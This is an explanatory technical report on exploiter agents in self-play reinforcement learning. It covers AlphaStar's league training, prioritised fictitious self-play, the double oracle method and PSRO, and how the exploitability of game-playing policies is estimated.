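# Exploiter agents in self-play training: finding and patching the weaknesses of learned strategies

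## Self-play and the weaknesses it leaves

An exploiter agent is a learning program trained only to beat a particular opponent that is itself still learning. This exposes the opponent's weaknesses during training, when it can still learn to fix them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the method widely known in 2019 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and researchers have since modified it and applied it in other fields. The method addresses a flaw in self-play, an older and simpler method in which an agent learns by playing against current or past copies of itself.

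Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) explains that the designer specifies the agent's goal but leaves open how it should behave. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that turns the agent's observations into a probability for each available action, and training changes the network's parameters. The reward can be very simple; AlphaStar's main one was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

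A game-playing agent needs an opponent, and self-play supplies one that is always of about the right strength, without anyone having to build it separately. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why matched strength matters using the Elo system for rating chess players, in which the chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve based on the difference between two ratings. The curve is nearly flat where the difference is large, so an agent that already wins almost every game gets almost no signal from a small change in its play, and it soon stops learning from a weak fixed opponent. Playing a copy of itself keeps the agent on the steep part of the curve, where small changes in play have more effect on the chance of winning. Self-play of this kind produced programs of superhuman strength in chess and Go.

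However, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, the method assumes that if each new version beats the one before it, it also beats all the earlier ones. This is true in a transitive game, where A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, so a single rating can rank every player. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between such agents (one side's gain is the other's loss, and both have the same options) splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which wins against some opponents come with losses against others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic.

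### How an agent can improve and stay beatable

Rock, paper, scissors is the smallest non-transitive game. An agent that favours rock and trains against a copy of itself learns to favour paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each step improves its play against the current copy, but after three steps it is back where it started. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* compares this to an agent "chasing its tail". A perfect learner, which always found the best answer to the latest copy, would go through the same cycle faster.

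StarCraft has many such cycles. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues searched the agents saved during AlphaStar's training for rock-paper-scissors triples in which each agent beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of the all-round agents they meant to use at the end. The all-round agents had trained against the exploiters, which at least partly explains why they formed so few cycles, so the small number doesn't show that cycles hardly matter among strong players. Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that an agent that looks clearly inferior within one population may belong to a cycle whose missing member nobody has found yet.

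Writers often confuse forgetting with cycling that the rules of a game make unavoidable, because the two look much the same from outside. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for instance, describes cyclic behaviour in which agents forget how to play against their earlier policies. But the causes differ. Under the rules of rock-paper-scissors, an agent that commits to scissors must lose to rock. In a game of several thousand decisions, one policy could in principle counter both an early attack and a slow build-up. Self-play, however, rewards only the responses needed against the current copy of the agent. Once that copy stops attacking early, training no longer maintains the defence, which can be lost as the same parameters change for other reasons.

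Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by taking an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over the course of training. In a reduced experiment with one map and one of the game's three races, plain self-play scored 46%, while three schemes that also trained against old opponents scored about 70%. Yet the self-play agent's Elo rating was 1519, close to the best scheme's 1540, so an average over test opponents can hide the fault almost completely. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting past versions as well-known problems of self-play.

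Cycling and forgetting both involve strategies that training has produced at some point, but other strategies never appear at all. Suppose a StarCraft agent has learned to handle ground units well but has never used air units. Building them takes resources, and the agent uses them badly at first, so its early attempts lose games it would otherwise have won. Reinforcement learning then makes those attempts rarer, and the agent gives up on air units long before it could have learned what they are good for. Vinyals and colleagues judge it highly improbable that naive exploration would find the precise sequence, thousands of steps long, that builds air units and uses them effectively. At each step the agent chooses among roughly 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions. Because the opponent is a copy of the agent, it doesn't build air units either, so the agent also gets no practice in defending against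 them.

AlphaStar's designers got around this problem mostly by using human data. They first trained the network to imitate human games, then penalised it for drifting too far from human choices. In their scaled-down experiments, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1540 for the full method. The gap suggests that exploration was the tightest constraint in StarCraft. DeepMind likewise wrote that even with a strong self-play system and a diverse set of opponents, there would be almost no chance of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge. *DiffFP* (2025), which trains agents for continuous control tasks, notes that self-play can also stall in transitive games, where strategies don't form cycles, when small changes no longer help or when the network cannot represent the better strategy.

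### The cannon rush

The strategies that expose such gaps are often crude. StarCraft players call them cheese. *Midgame Moves*, an article by the game's publisher, Blizzard, describes cheese as unexpected early pressure meant to do massive damage before the opponent is ready. This report uses the term for a risky, specialised plan that wins only if the opponent is unprepared.

The cannon rush is the standard example. Two players each start with a small base and a few workers, then gather resources, put up buildings and raise an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Neither player can see what the other is doing without sending a unit to look. One of the three races, the Protoss, can build photon cannons, stationary guns that normally protect a base. In a cannon rush, the player sends a worker across the map in the opening minutes and builds the cannons at the opponent's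 base instead. Altered Gamer's *Defeating the Cannon Rush* describes the sequence. The player builds a pylon, which powers nearby buildings, and a forge, which unlocks cannons, then adds one cannon after another, each closer in, until they reach the workers or the main building.

An opponent who scouts early and knows the counter can stop a cannon rush, and the attacker has then wasted scarce early resources on cannons in the wrong place. Liquipedia's *PartinG's "Adios Amigo" Cannon Rush (vs. Zerg)*, a page in an encyclopedia of competitive play, classes one version as cheese for this reason and calls it completely ineffective against one common opening. Yet professionals used that version in the grand finals of two major tournaments, in 2018 and 2020. Cheese works at any level of play when the defender has not prepared for it.

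A self-trained agent can easily become such a defender. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reports that in the first version of AlphaStar's training, agents favoured "cheesy" cannon rushes early on and discarded them later, as others learned to beat them. In plain self-play this is dangerous, because once the rush disappears from the games, agents no longer practise against it. To test AlphaStar against strategies held out of its training, Vinyals and colleagues later prepared 17 opponents that followed hand-picked plans, including a cannon rush and early flying units.

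### Measuring the weakness

Ding observes that many well-known game-playing systems have demonstrated their strength against fixed programs, average players or a few experts in a handful of games. An opponent with more time can study the agent, adapt, and exploit its weaknesses. Game theory provides a measure of how much such an opponent could gain.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given fixed opponent, or against a fixed mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so that nobody gains by deviating alone. Two-player zero-sum games have a further property, which the minimax theorem establishes: the most that one side can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other side can hold it. That common number is the value of the game. The exploitability of a policy π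 is what the best possible opponent earns against it, beyond that value:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\nu}\, u(\nu, \pi) - v$$

Here u(ν, π) is the expected payoff to an opponent who plays strategy ν against π, and v is the value of the game to the opponent. In a symmetric game v is zero.

Suppose an agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.25 per game. Paper is therefore the best response, and the agent's exploitability is 0.25. If the agent instead played each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium strategy, every response would average zero. But the agent would also average zero against weak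 opponents, such as one who always plays rock. An agent with low exploitability loses little on average even to the strongest opponent, but it may not take full advantage of weak ones.

Papers calculate these figures in different ways. Ding sums the gaps of both players' strategies, which would give 0.5 if the agent above played both sides. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) averages the payoffs of the best responses, which would give 0.25 in the same case.

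For a game the size of StarCraft, nobody can compute the maximum in the formula, so researchers estimate it by freezing the agent and training a new one to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents earned about 1.0 units per round against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against much later versions. Such an estimate can only be too low, since a cleverer or longer-trained opponent might have earned more. An exploiter does nearly the same thing, but during training, when the agent can still learn from the result.

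### Training against the past

The first remedy for cycling was fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. In fictitious play, a player responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far instead of the latest move. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 60% of the time, to which the response is to play paper more often.

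Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors both start with rock, then always play the best reply to the other's record of past moves. They play paper next, and again in the third round, because paper is still the best reply to a record of half rock and half paper. Scissors becomes the better reply only once paper makes up enough of the record, and rock returns only after a longer run of scissors. The players keep cycling through the three moves, but more and more slowly, and each move's share of the record approaches a third. With this process, in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the exploitability of the average strategy approaches zero, but the latest reply on its own may be as easy to beat as ever.

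Fictitious self-play (FSP) applies the idea to learning agents by training the agent against a uniform mixture of all its past versions. Heinrich and Silver built a neural version in which one network learns the best response and a second imitates the agent's past best responses, so that the agent can play its average strategy. In Leduc Hold'em, a small form of poker, it approached an equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0.06, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

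Training against past versions uses up time on games from which the agent learns little, because most old versions are weak. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared the two approaches in a card game with a small training budget. An agent trained against its current self won 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted opponent, while one trained against saved earlier versions won 40.6%. The difference is small, and longer training might reverse it, according to the paper. Win rates against scripted opponents are also a poor measure of exploitability. The loss in strength was much larger in AlphaStar's reduced experiments, where FSP eliminated most of the forgetting but its agent reached a rating of only 1143, compared with 1519 for plain self-play.

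A uniform mixture also gives little weight to the few opponents that exploit a weakness. AlphaStar's full training run created almost 900 saved players. If an agent faced them all equally often and lost every game to one of them, those losses would make up about 0.1% of its games, and it could improve its average more easily by working on almost anything else. Vinyals and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that exploits are strong but rare, so a learner facing a uniform mixture can ignore them. Worse, the mixture contains only strategies that training has already produced, so if no past version ever built aircraft, the agent won't face aircraft however many past versions it plays.

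DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents, and took its next idea from how people practise. A player who wants to improve may ask a friend to train a particular strategy with them. The friend's task is to find a flaw in the player's game and keep attacking it until the player fixes it, so the friend doesn't need to be good against everyone, or even to play sensibly by ordinary standards.

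## How a league with exploiters is trained

AlphaStar's league automatically provides training partners for its agents. Some agents train to beat all the others, while some train only to find flaws in them. The league keeps frozen copies of every agent for the rest to practise against. This section describes the procedure that Vinyals and colleagues published in 2019.

### Imitating human games

Every agent in the league began as an imitation of human players. For each race, Vinyals and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a set of 971,000 games, all by players in the top 22% of Blizzard's ratings. The network learned to predict the player's action at each step from the player's observations. A second round of training, on only 16,000 games won by much stronger players, raised the Protoss network's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" program from 87% to 96%.

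The network also received z, a summary of the strategy the human player had followed. z lists the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, along with the units, buildings and upgrades present during the game. The researchers blanked out z in 10% of cases, so the network also learned to play without a plan.

Before any reinforcement learning, the agents trained by imitation already ranked above 84% of human players. They could build every unit in the game, and their play varied considerably from one game to the next. That variety matters more for the league than their strength, because exploiters return to the imitation network whenever they start a new search.

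### Twelve learners and a table of results

The league trained 12 agents at once. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents trained to beat every opponent, and they were the ones DeepMind used at the end. The main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, while the league exploiters trained to find strategies that beat the whole league. A frozen copy of any of these agents is called a player.

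A central program, the coordinator, kept a payoff table with the estimated win rate for each pairing. Since a learner changes while the players stay fixed, these estimates soon go out of date, so extra machines played evaluation games to keep them current. Each learner goes through the following loop:

1. The coordinator draws an opponent, using the rules for that type of learner.
2. The two play a full game, and the learner receives its reward.
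3. The learner updates its parameters.
4. The coordinator enters the result in the payoff table.
5. If the learner meets the freezing rule for its type, the coordinator saves a copy of it in the league as a new player.
6. If the learner is an exploiter, the coordinator may then reset it to the imitation network.

In practice the steps overlap because each learner runs 16,000 games at once. The three types of agent differ only in their opponents, freezing rules and reset rules. In the table, PFSP stands for prioritised fictitious self-play, which samples past players by how hard they are to beat.

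| Type | Number | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all players; 15% PFSP against forgotten main players and past main exploiters | Every 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past copies while the exploiter is too weak | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps | Always, after freezing |
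| League exploiter | 6 | PFSP against all players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps | 25% probability, after freezing |

A learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps took roughly 11 hours.

When a main exploiter challenges the current main agent in step 3, only the exploiter learns from the game, a detail that is easy to get wrong. In an undated forum post, *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*, an engineer rebuilding the league for another game describes what happened when both sides learned. The main agent picked up habits that punished weak exploiters but left it open to stronger opponents. The exploiters fell further behind, and training collapsed. The results looked better once the engineer excluded these games from the main agent's training. This is one person's experience with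 one game, without a controlled comparison, but the explanation is plausible because a freshly reset exploiter is a poor opponent and challenges the main agent very often.

The rule also means that a main agent never trains against an exploiter that is still learning, only against copies of it that the coordinator has frozen.

### What each type of agent does

Main agents spend 35% of their games in self-play against the latest main agents of all three races, to keep self-play's fast learning. Half of their games use PFSP against every player in the league. The last 15% target specific weaknesses by matching the agent against past main exploiters that still beat it and old main players it can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents, these games also go to self-play.

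An open-source version of the league, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, shows one way to program this check. The code first looks for past main exploiters that win too often against the main agent. If there are none, it looks for past main players against which the agent's win rate has dropped below a threshold. A low win rate can be a sign of forgetting, but it can also occur because the opponent is a recent copy. An agent wins only about half its games against a copy made an hour ago, because the two are almost the same. A better sign of forgetting is an older copy that is harder to beat than a newer one. DI-engine's code includes a function for this test, but the developers have disabled it, so the code can treat recent copies as forgotten ones.

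Main exploiters have a harder start. After a reset they play like the imitation network, whose average rating among human players was 3,699, while the final main agents averaged about 6,050. Under the rating formula that Vinyals and colleagues used for matches against people, the weaker side would win fewer than one game in 10,000. Because an exploiter that loses every game has nothing to learn from, it practises against past copies of the main agents, mostly those near its own level, until it has at least a 20% chance of beating the current ones.

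The paper's description of this rule is ambiguous, because it also says that exploiters practise in this way "half of the time". DI-engine's code leaves out the random choice and uses only the win rate. The final code in the forum post does the same, but sets the threshold at 10% instead of 20%.

League exploiters train against all the players in the league, including frozen exploiters. They look for what Vinyals and colleagues call global blind spots, which are strategies that no player in the league can beat. A league exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset after each round, so it trains for four rounds on average before it starts again. The paper doesn't explain the 25% figure, but an agent that has to beat several hundred players presumably needs longer to develop than one that has to beat three.

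Resets keep the exploiters from getting stuck. An exploiter that has found one trick tends to keep refining it, because any new plan does worse at first. Resetting it to the imitation network restores the whole range of human openings, so it may find a different trick next time.

Exploiters probably joined the league by running out of time much more often than by reaching a 70% win rate. Vinyals and colleagues date the 40th copy of a main agent to day 20, or one copy every 12 hours. If all 12 learners kept that pace and every exploiter used its full time, the run would have created about 920 players in 44 days. The actual total was almost 900, and early successes could only have raised it. So an exploiter's presence in the league is not evidence that it found a serious weakness. This does little harm to the main agents' training, because PFSP gives them few games against players that pose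 no threat.

### Choosing opponents by difficulty

PFSP wastes fewer games than fictitious self-play on players that the learner always beats. Let x<sub>B</sub> be the learner's win rate against player B. The coordinator picks B with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate players C, and f is a weighting function. AlphaStar uses two of them:

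$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad\qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$$

The default, f<sub>hard</sub>, gives the most games to the players that beat the learner most often and none to players that the learner always beats. A larger exponent p concentrates the games on fewer opponents. The paper's main text describes p = 1, where an opponent's share of games is proportional to how often it beats the learner. DI-engine's code uses p = 2.

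To see why the weighting matters, suppose a main agent faces 100 players. It wins 95% of its games against 99 of them, but only 10% against the last, which plays a rush. Scouting early would raise its win rate against the rush to 60%, but would use resources and so lower its win rate against everyone else to 93%. Reinforcement learning will teach the agent to scout only if scouting raises its average result over the games it plays.

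Under uniform sampling, the rush makes up 1% of games. The patch lowers the agent's mean win rate from 94.2% to 92.7%, so the agent doesn't learn it. With p = 2, the rush has a weight of 0.9² = 0.81. The other 99 players each have a weight of 0.05² = 0.0025, which adds up to about 0.25. The rush then makes up about 77% of games, so the patch raises the agent's mean win rate from about 30% to 68%.

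| Weighting | Games against the rush | Mean win rate before the patch | Mean win rate after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| x(1 − x) | 2% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| (1 − x)<sup>1</sup> | 15% | 81.9% | 87.9% |
| (1 − x)<sup>2</sup> | 77% | 29.9% | 67.7% |

These figures are for sampling probabilities that stay fixed while the agent learns, but in the real league the coordinator keeps adjusting them. With p = 2, the rush's share drops from 77% to about 25% after the patch. The agent then plays more games against its other opponents, in which it can win back the two points it lost against them.

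Vinyals and colleagues describe f<sub>hard</sub> as a smooth approximation of max-min optimisation, which means maximising the learner's lowest win rate against any player. Fictitious self-play maximises the average instead. A short calculation shows how the exponent moves training from one goal towards the other. At any moment, the updates push up the learner's win rates, each weighted by (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>. Apart from a scaling factor, that is the same as pushing down

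$$L = \sum_B (1-x_B)^{p+1}$$

because a small rise in x<sub>B</sub> reduces its term in the sum in proportion to (1 − x<sub>B</sub>)<sup>p</sup>. If p is 0, L is simply the sum of the learner's failure rates, and reducing it raises the average win rate. As p grows, the largest failure rate makes up more and more of the sum, until only the worst opponent counts. In the example with p = 2, the patch cuts L from 0.74 to 0.10, even though the agent now loses slightly more often to 99 of its 100 opponents.

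This calculation counts a draw as a failure to win. That matters little in StarCraft, where draws are rare, but the engineer in the forum post was working with a game that often ends in a draw and had to decide how to count draws. The code in the post weights a main agent's opponents by how often they win, and an exploiter's opponents by how often the exploiter fails to win.

Concentrating on the hardest opponents can also waste games. If the agent in the example had no chance against the rush, f<sub>hard</sub> with p = 2 would still spend 80% of the agent's games on the rush, and the agent might never get a win to learn from. The alternative, f<sub>var</sub>, is largest at a win rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so the learner mostly meets opponents around its own level. AlphaStar uses it for main exploiters and struggling main agents. In DI-engine's code, for example, a main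 agent that loses too often to another current main agent plays past copies of that opponent instead. f<sub>var</sub> helps a weak learner catch up, but it does little to fix a rare weakness in a strong one. As the table shows, it would not have fixed the agent's weakness to the rush.

Like uniform sampling, PFSP can draw only on strategies that some player already uses, so the league depends on its exploiters to find new ones.

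### One weakness from discovery to patch

Suppose the three main agents have stopped scouting in the opening minutes, because none of their recent opponents attacked early. A cannon rush would now beat them, but none of them plays it, so self-play never reveals the problem.

A main exploiter has just been reset to the imitation network. Some human players in the recordings used cannon rushes, so the exploiter occasionally tries one too. It starts against old copies of the main agents and loses most of its games, but it wins more often when it builds cannons near the enemy base. Training makes these openings more common and improves their timing. Once the exploiter wins more than 20% of its games, it moves on to the current main agents, which are unprepared for the cannons, and its win rate climbs past 70% against all three. The coordinator then adds a frozen copy to the league and resets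 the exploiter.

If the rush worked against only one of the three main agents, the exploiter would fail the 70% test, but a copy of it would still join the league when it reached its time limit. The coordinator tracks each main agent's results separately, so the vulnerable agent would face the rush often.

Until now, the main agents haven't trained against the rush. With the numbers from the example, it now takes up 77% of a main agent's PFSP games, or about 38% of all its games, plus most of the 15% set aside for dangerous exploiters and forgotten players. About half of the agent's training is therefore against this one opponent, and early scouting helps in most of those games.

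As the agent learns to scout and respond, its win rate against the rush rises to 60%. The rush's share of all games falls to about 12%, and the exploiter no longer counts as dangerous. The other players in the league limit how cautious the agent can become. If it neglected its economy to guard against the rush, it would start losing to opponents it used to beat, and their weights would rise.

The frozen rush player stays in the league permanently. If the main agent later stops scouting, its win rate against the rush player drops, and the coordinator schedules more games between them. The next main exploiter starts over, and because the rush no longer works well, it has to look for another weakness.

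The exploiter does not need to be a good StarCraft player. Many weaker opponents could beat its rush just by scouting, but it has no reason to prepare for them. It contributes only the games that the main agent loses, and nobody will use it after training. Because it does not have to be robust, it can put all its training into a single plan, while the main agent has the much larger task of learning sound answers to every strategy in the game.

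The training loop fixes a weakness only if an exploiter finds it before its training time runs out and the main agent can learn a response that helps its overall results more than it hurts them.

### How human data makes exploits reachable

An exploiter can improve a cannon rush only if it sometimes plays one. Suppose the rush takes ten unusual decisions in a row. If the starting policy makes each with a probability of one half, it completes the sequence about once in 1,000 games. With 16,000 games running at once, the exploiter would soon have many examples to learn from. If each decision had a probability of 1%, the sequence would come up once in 10<sup>20</sup> games, and the exploiter would never find it. Starting from human play makes such decisions more likely, so the exploiter has much less searching to do.

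Reinforcement learning can quickly destroy this advantage. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, as DeepMind points out, and an agent abandons the harder ones, as it gave up on air units in the earlier example. A copy trained this way would be a poor starting point for new strategies.

AlphaStar's designers used human data in two further ways to prevent this. The first is the penalty for drifting away from human choices, which applies throughout training. It grows as the probabilities the agent assigns to its choices move further from those of the imitation network, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An agent can still drop a human habit that loses games, but only if the gain outweighs the penalty.

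The second applies to the main agents, which in some games receive a strategy summary z from a random human game and small extra rewards for following it. For the build order, the reward depends on the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human one. For the remaining statistics, it depends on how many entries differ. Each of these rewards is active with a probability of 25%, so the main agents also spend many games only trying to win. This training helps a single network keep using a wide range of openings, and since main agents also play each other, it gives them more varied opponents. In the matches against people, the agents received no z and chose their own strategies.

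However, the penalty for moving away from the imitation network also discourages exploits that no human would think of, which are already hard to find. The league therefore searches most thoroughly for weaknesses that human-like play can reach. This suited AlphaStar, whose designers wanted it to be robust against likely human opponents, but it is a weaker test of robustness against opponents that can play in any way they like. The approach also needs a large collection of human games, and choosing what to include in z took knowledge of StarCraft. Huang, Wu and colleagues later gave the exploiters explicit goals to direct their search, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*.

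### The cost

The full run lasted 44 days. Each of the 12 learners used 32 of Google's third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks. At 50,000 steps per second, each learner would have processed nearly 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, put the total at 3,072 TPU cores and 50,400 CPU cores, with 192,000 simultaneous games.

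Exploiters used three quarters of the computing power, because nine of the 12 learners were exploiters and every learner had the same hardware. DeepMind never intended to use these agents outside training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that having three types of agent greatly increases computation. Some more recent systems need less. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker agent, trains against a league of fixed size, its own past versions and a set of hand-made flawed opponents.

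Han and colleagues also tried to run AlphaStar's method with less computing power. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing a single race. It generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at about 1/30. The main agent kept improving, but in several attempts it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a narrow range of units. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little. The result shows that copying the league's rules is not enough to get AlphaStar's variety of strategies. It doesn't show how much computing power the method needs, because their networks were also much smaller than AlphaStar's.

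## What game theory promises and where the promise stops

AlphaStar's league builds a population by adding one trained opponent after another. A simpler procedure of this kind from game theory provably ends in a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. The league is based on the same logic but meets few of those conditions.

### The double oracle method

The simpler procedure is the double oracle method. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced it for a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary watches through sensors the robot cannot detect. The robot chooses a path and the adversary chooses where to put the sensors, neither knowing the other's choice. There are far too many paths to list, but finding the best one is easy if the sensor positions are known, and a similar routine finds the best sensor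 positions against known paths. Each routine is an "oracle", and the method uses one per player.

Each player starts with a single arbitrary strategy, and the method then repeats three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only the strategies found so far. The result is an equilibrium mixture for each player.
2. For each player, find a best response to the other's mixture, searching all the strategies in the full game.
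3. Add these responses to the populations. If neither is new, stop.

In rock, paper, scissors the two players are in the same position, so one population can stand for both. Starting from rock alone, the method runs as follows:

| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Gain from the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
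| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Any move | 0 |

Self-play would find the same two moves in the same order, then return to rock. The double oracle method keeps all three moves and computes a mix of them against which no response gains anything.

This method always finds an equilibrium in a finite game. Each round either adds a new strategy or stops, and there are only finitely many strategies to add, so the method must eventually stop. When it does, neither player has a better reply anywhere in the full game, which is what an equilibrium means. In the worst case the method has to add every strategy, as it did here, but it often needs only a small fraction of them. In one of the robot problems, with 328 possible sensor placements, it finished after 47 rounds and took 8.4 seconds, compared with 104 seconds for solving the whole game at once.

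Each round also gives an upper and a lower limit on the value of the game, one from each player's best response, because a best response earns the most that anyone can earn against the opponent's mixture. A user who stops early therefore knows the largest possible error. In the example, the limits are 1 and −1 in the first round and both are 0 in the last.

### Populations of trained policies

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to games where nobody can calculate an exact best response. In this version, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each strategy in the population is a complete policy, usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the current mixture. These opponents are frozen, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem.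 The new policy then plays the existing ones to fill in a payoff table, which a solver uses to calculate the next mixture. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these extra games as the method's main computational bottleneck.

PSRO doesn't specify the mixture of policies, and several older methods are special cases of it. An equilibrium mixture gives the double oracle method, and a uniform one gives fictitious self-play. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, a close relative of plain self-play.

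The league's exploiters fit this scheme fairly well. A main exploiter approximates a best response to a mixture containing only the latest main agents, while a league exploiter approximates a best response to a mixture over the whole league. Some researchers go further and class AlphaStar as an application of PSRO, including McAleer, Wang and colleagues in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022).

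The main agents fit less well, because PSRO trains a policy and then freezes it, whereas a main agent keeps learning for the whole run while its opponents change. The league also never draws opponents from an equilibrium mixture, but uses PFSP, whose weights depend on which players the learner currently finds hard. The double oracle proof therefore doesn't carry over, and league training has no convergence proof of its own. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) makes this point about AlphaStar. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes DeepMind's agent for the board game, makes a broader criticism that methods that stabilise learning by training against past versions lack theoretical foundations and are hard to tune.

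Even PSRO itself, run on a large game, falls short of what the double oracle proof promises.

### Approximate responses

The proof assumes that the oracle always finds the best response, but reinforcement learning may not. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that a high-quality response is not guaranteed, especially in complex tasks. If training misses a profitable response, the method can stop too early, and its bounds on the game's value are no longer reliable.

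*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that PSRO still converges if it keeps adding new policies, whether or not they are best responses. But the argument relies on eventually covering the strategies that matter, which may require adding every strategy, and that is impossible in a game like StarCraft.

Exact responses wouldn't necessarily make the method fast either. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, give an example in which two players each pick a number. The player with the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The equilibrium is to pick the highest number allowed. The best response to 5 is 6, the best response to 6 is 7, and so on, so the population climbs one number at a time. If the players spell out their numbers in 20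 binary digits, they have about a million numbers to choose from, and from a random start the method typically needs hundreds of thousands of rounds. Each extra digit doubles the work. Zhang and Sandholm constructed this example as a worst case, and they say that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough to reach strong play.

Learned responses also go out of date. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) shows why with a game in which one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the payoff is their product. Whenever x changes sign, the best y flips from one extreme to the other, and a learner that has adapted to positive x has to start again. Martin and Sandholm suggest keeping several responses at once, so that each can specialise in one kind of behaviour. A league does something similar when it stores frozen exploiters, although these no longer adapt.

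### What a failed search proves

Suppose an exploiter ν̂ (the best one a search has found) earns u(ν̂, π) against a policy π. The best possible opponent earns at least as much:

$$u(\hat{\nu}, \pi) \le \max_{\nu}\, u(\nu, \pi)$$

If ν̂ earns more than the value of the game, over enough games to rule out luck, then π has a weakness at least as large as the excess. This is true however the search found ν̂ and however badly ν̂ plays against other opponents. If the search finds nothing, the inequality still holds, but we learn almost nothing about π. The policy may be sound, or the searcher may have been too weak, started in the wrong place or run out of time.

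Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much of a strategy's exploitability a search can miss. They used two search methods to attack simple strategies with known exploitability in a reduced form of two-player no-limit poker. One was a general method that combines reinforcement learning with tree search. The other, local best response, looks only a short way ahead and relies on a hand-written rule about poker.

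| Target strategy | Found by learned search | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 99% | 65% |

Each searcher missed about a third of the available winnings against a target that the other exploited almost completely. The hand-written rule assumes an opponent who always calls, which explains its success in the first row, but beating a random player requires looking further ahead than the rule does. Since every result is a lower bound, the highest one is the best estimate, and it makes sense to attack a policy with several kinds of searcher.

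In the chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues, the learned searcher beat a version of an AlphaZero-style agent trained for 50,000 updates, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. The agent was still far from unbeatable, since even at full strength it could not beat the conventional chess program Stockfish above level 5. They think the searcher failed because it never won a game against the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from. AlphaStar's main exploiters avoid this problem after a reset by starting against weaker opponents.

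So an exploiter that passes the 70% test shows that the main agents have a weakness, but a failure to pass before time runs out is very weak evidence that they have none, especially when it comes to exploits that no human would try.

Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find an exploit.

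### A robust mixture and a robust agent

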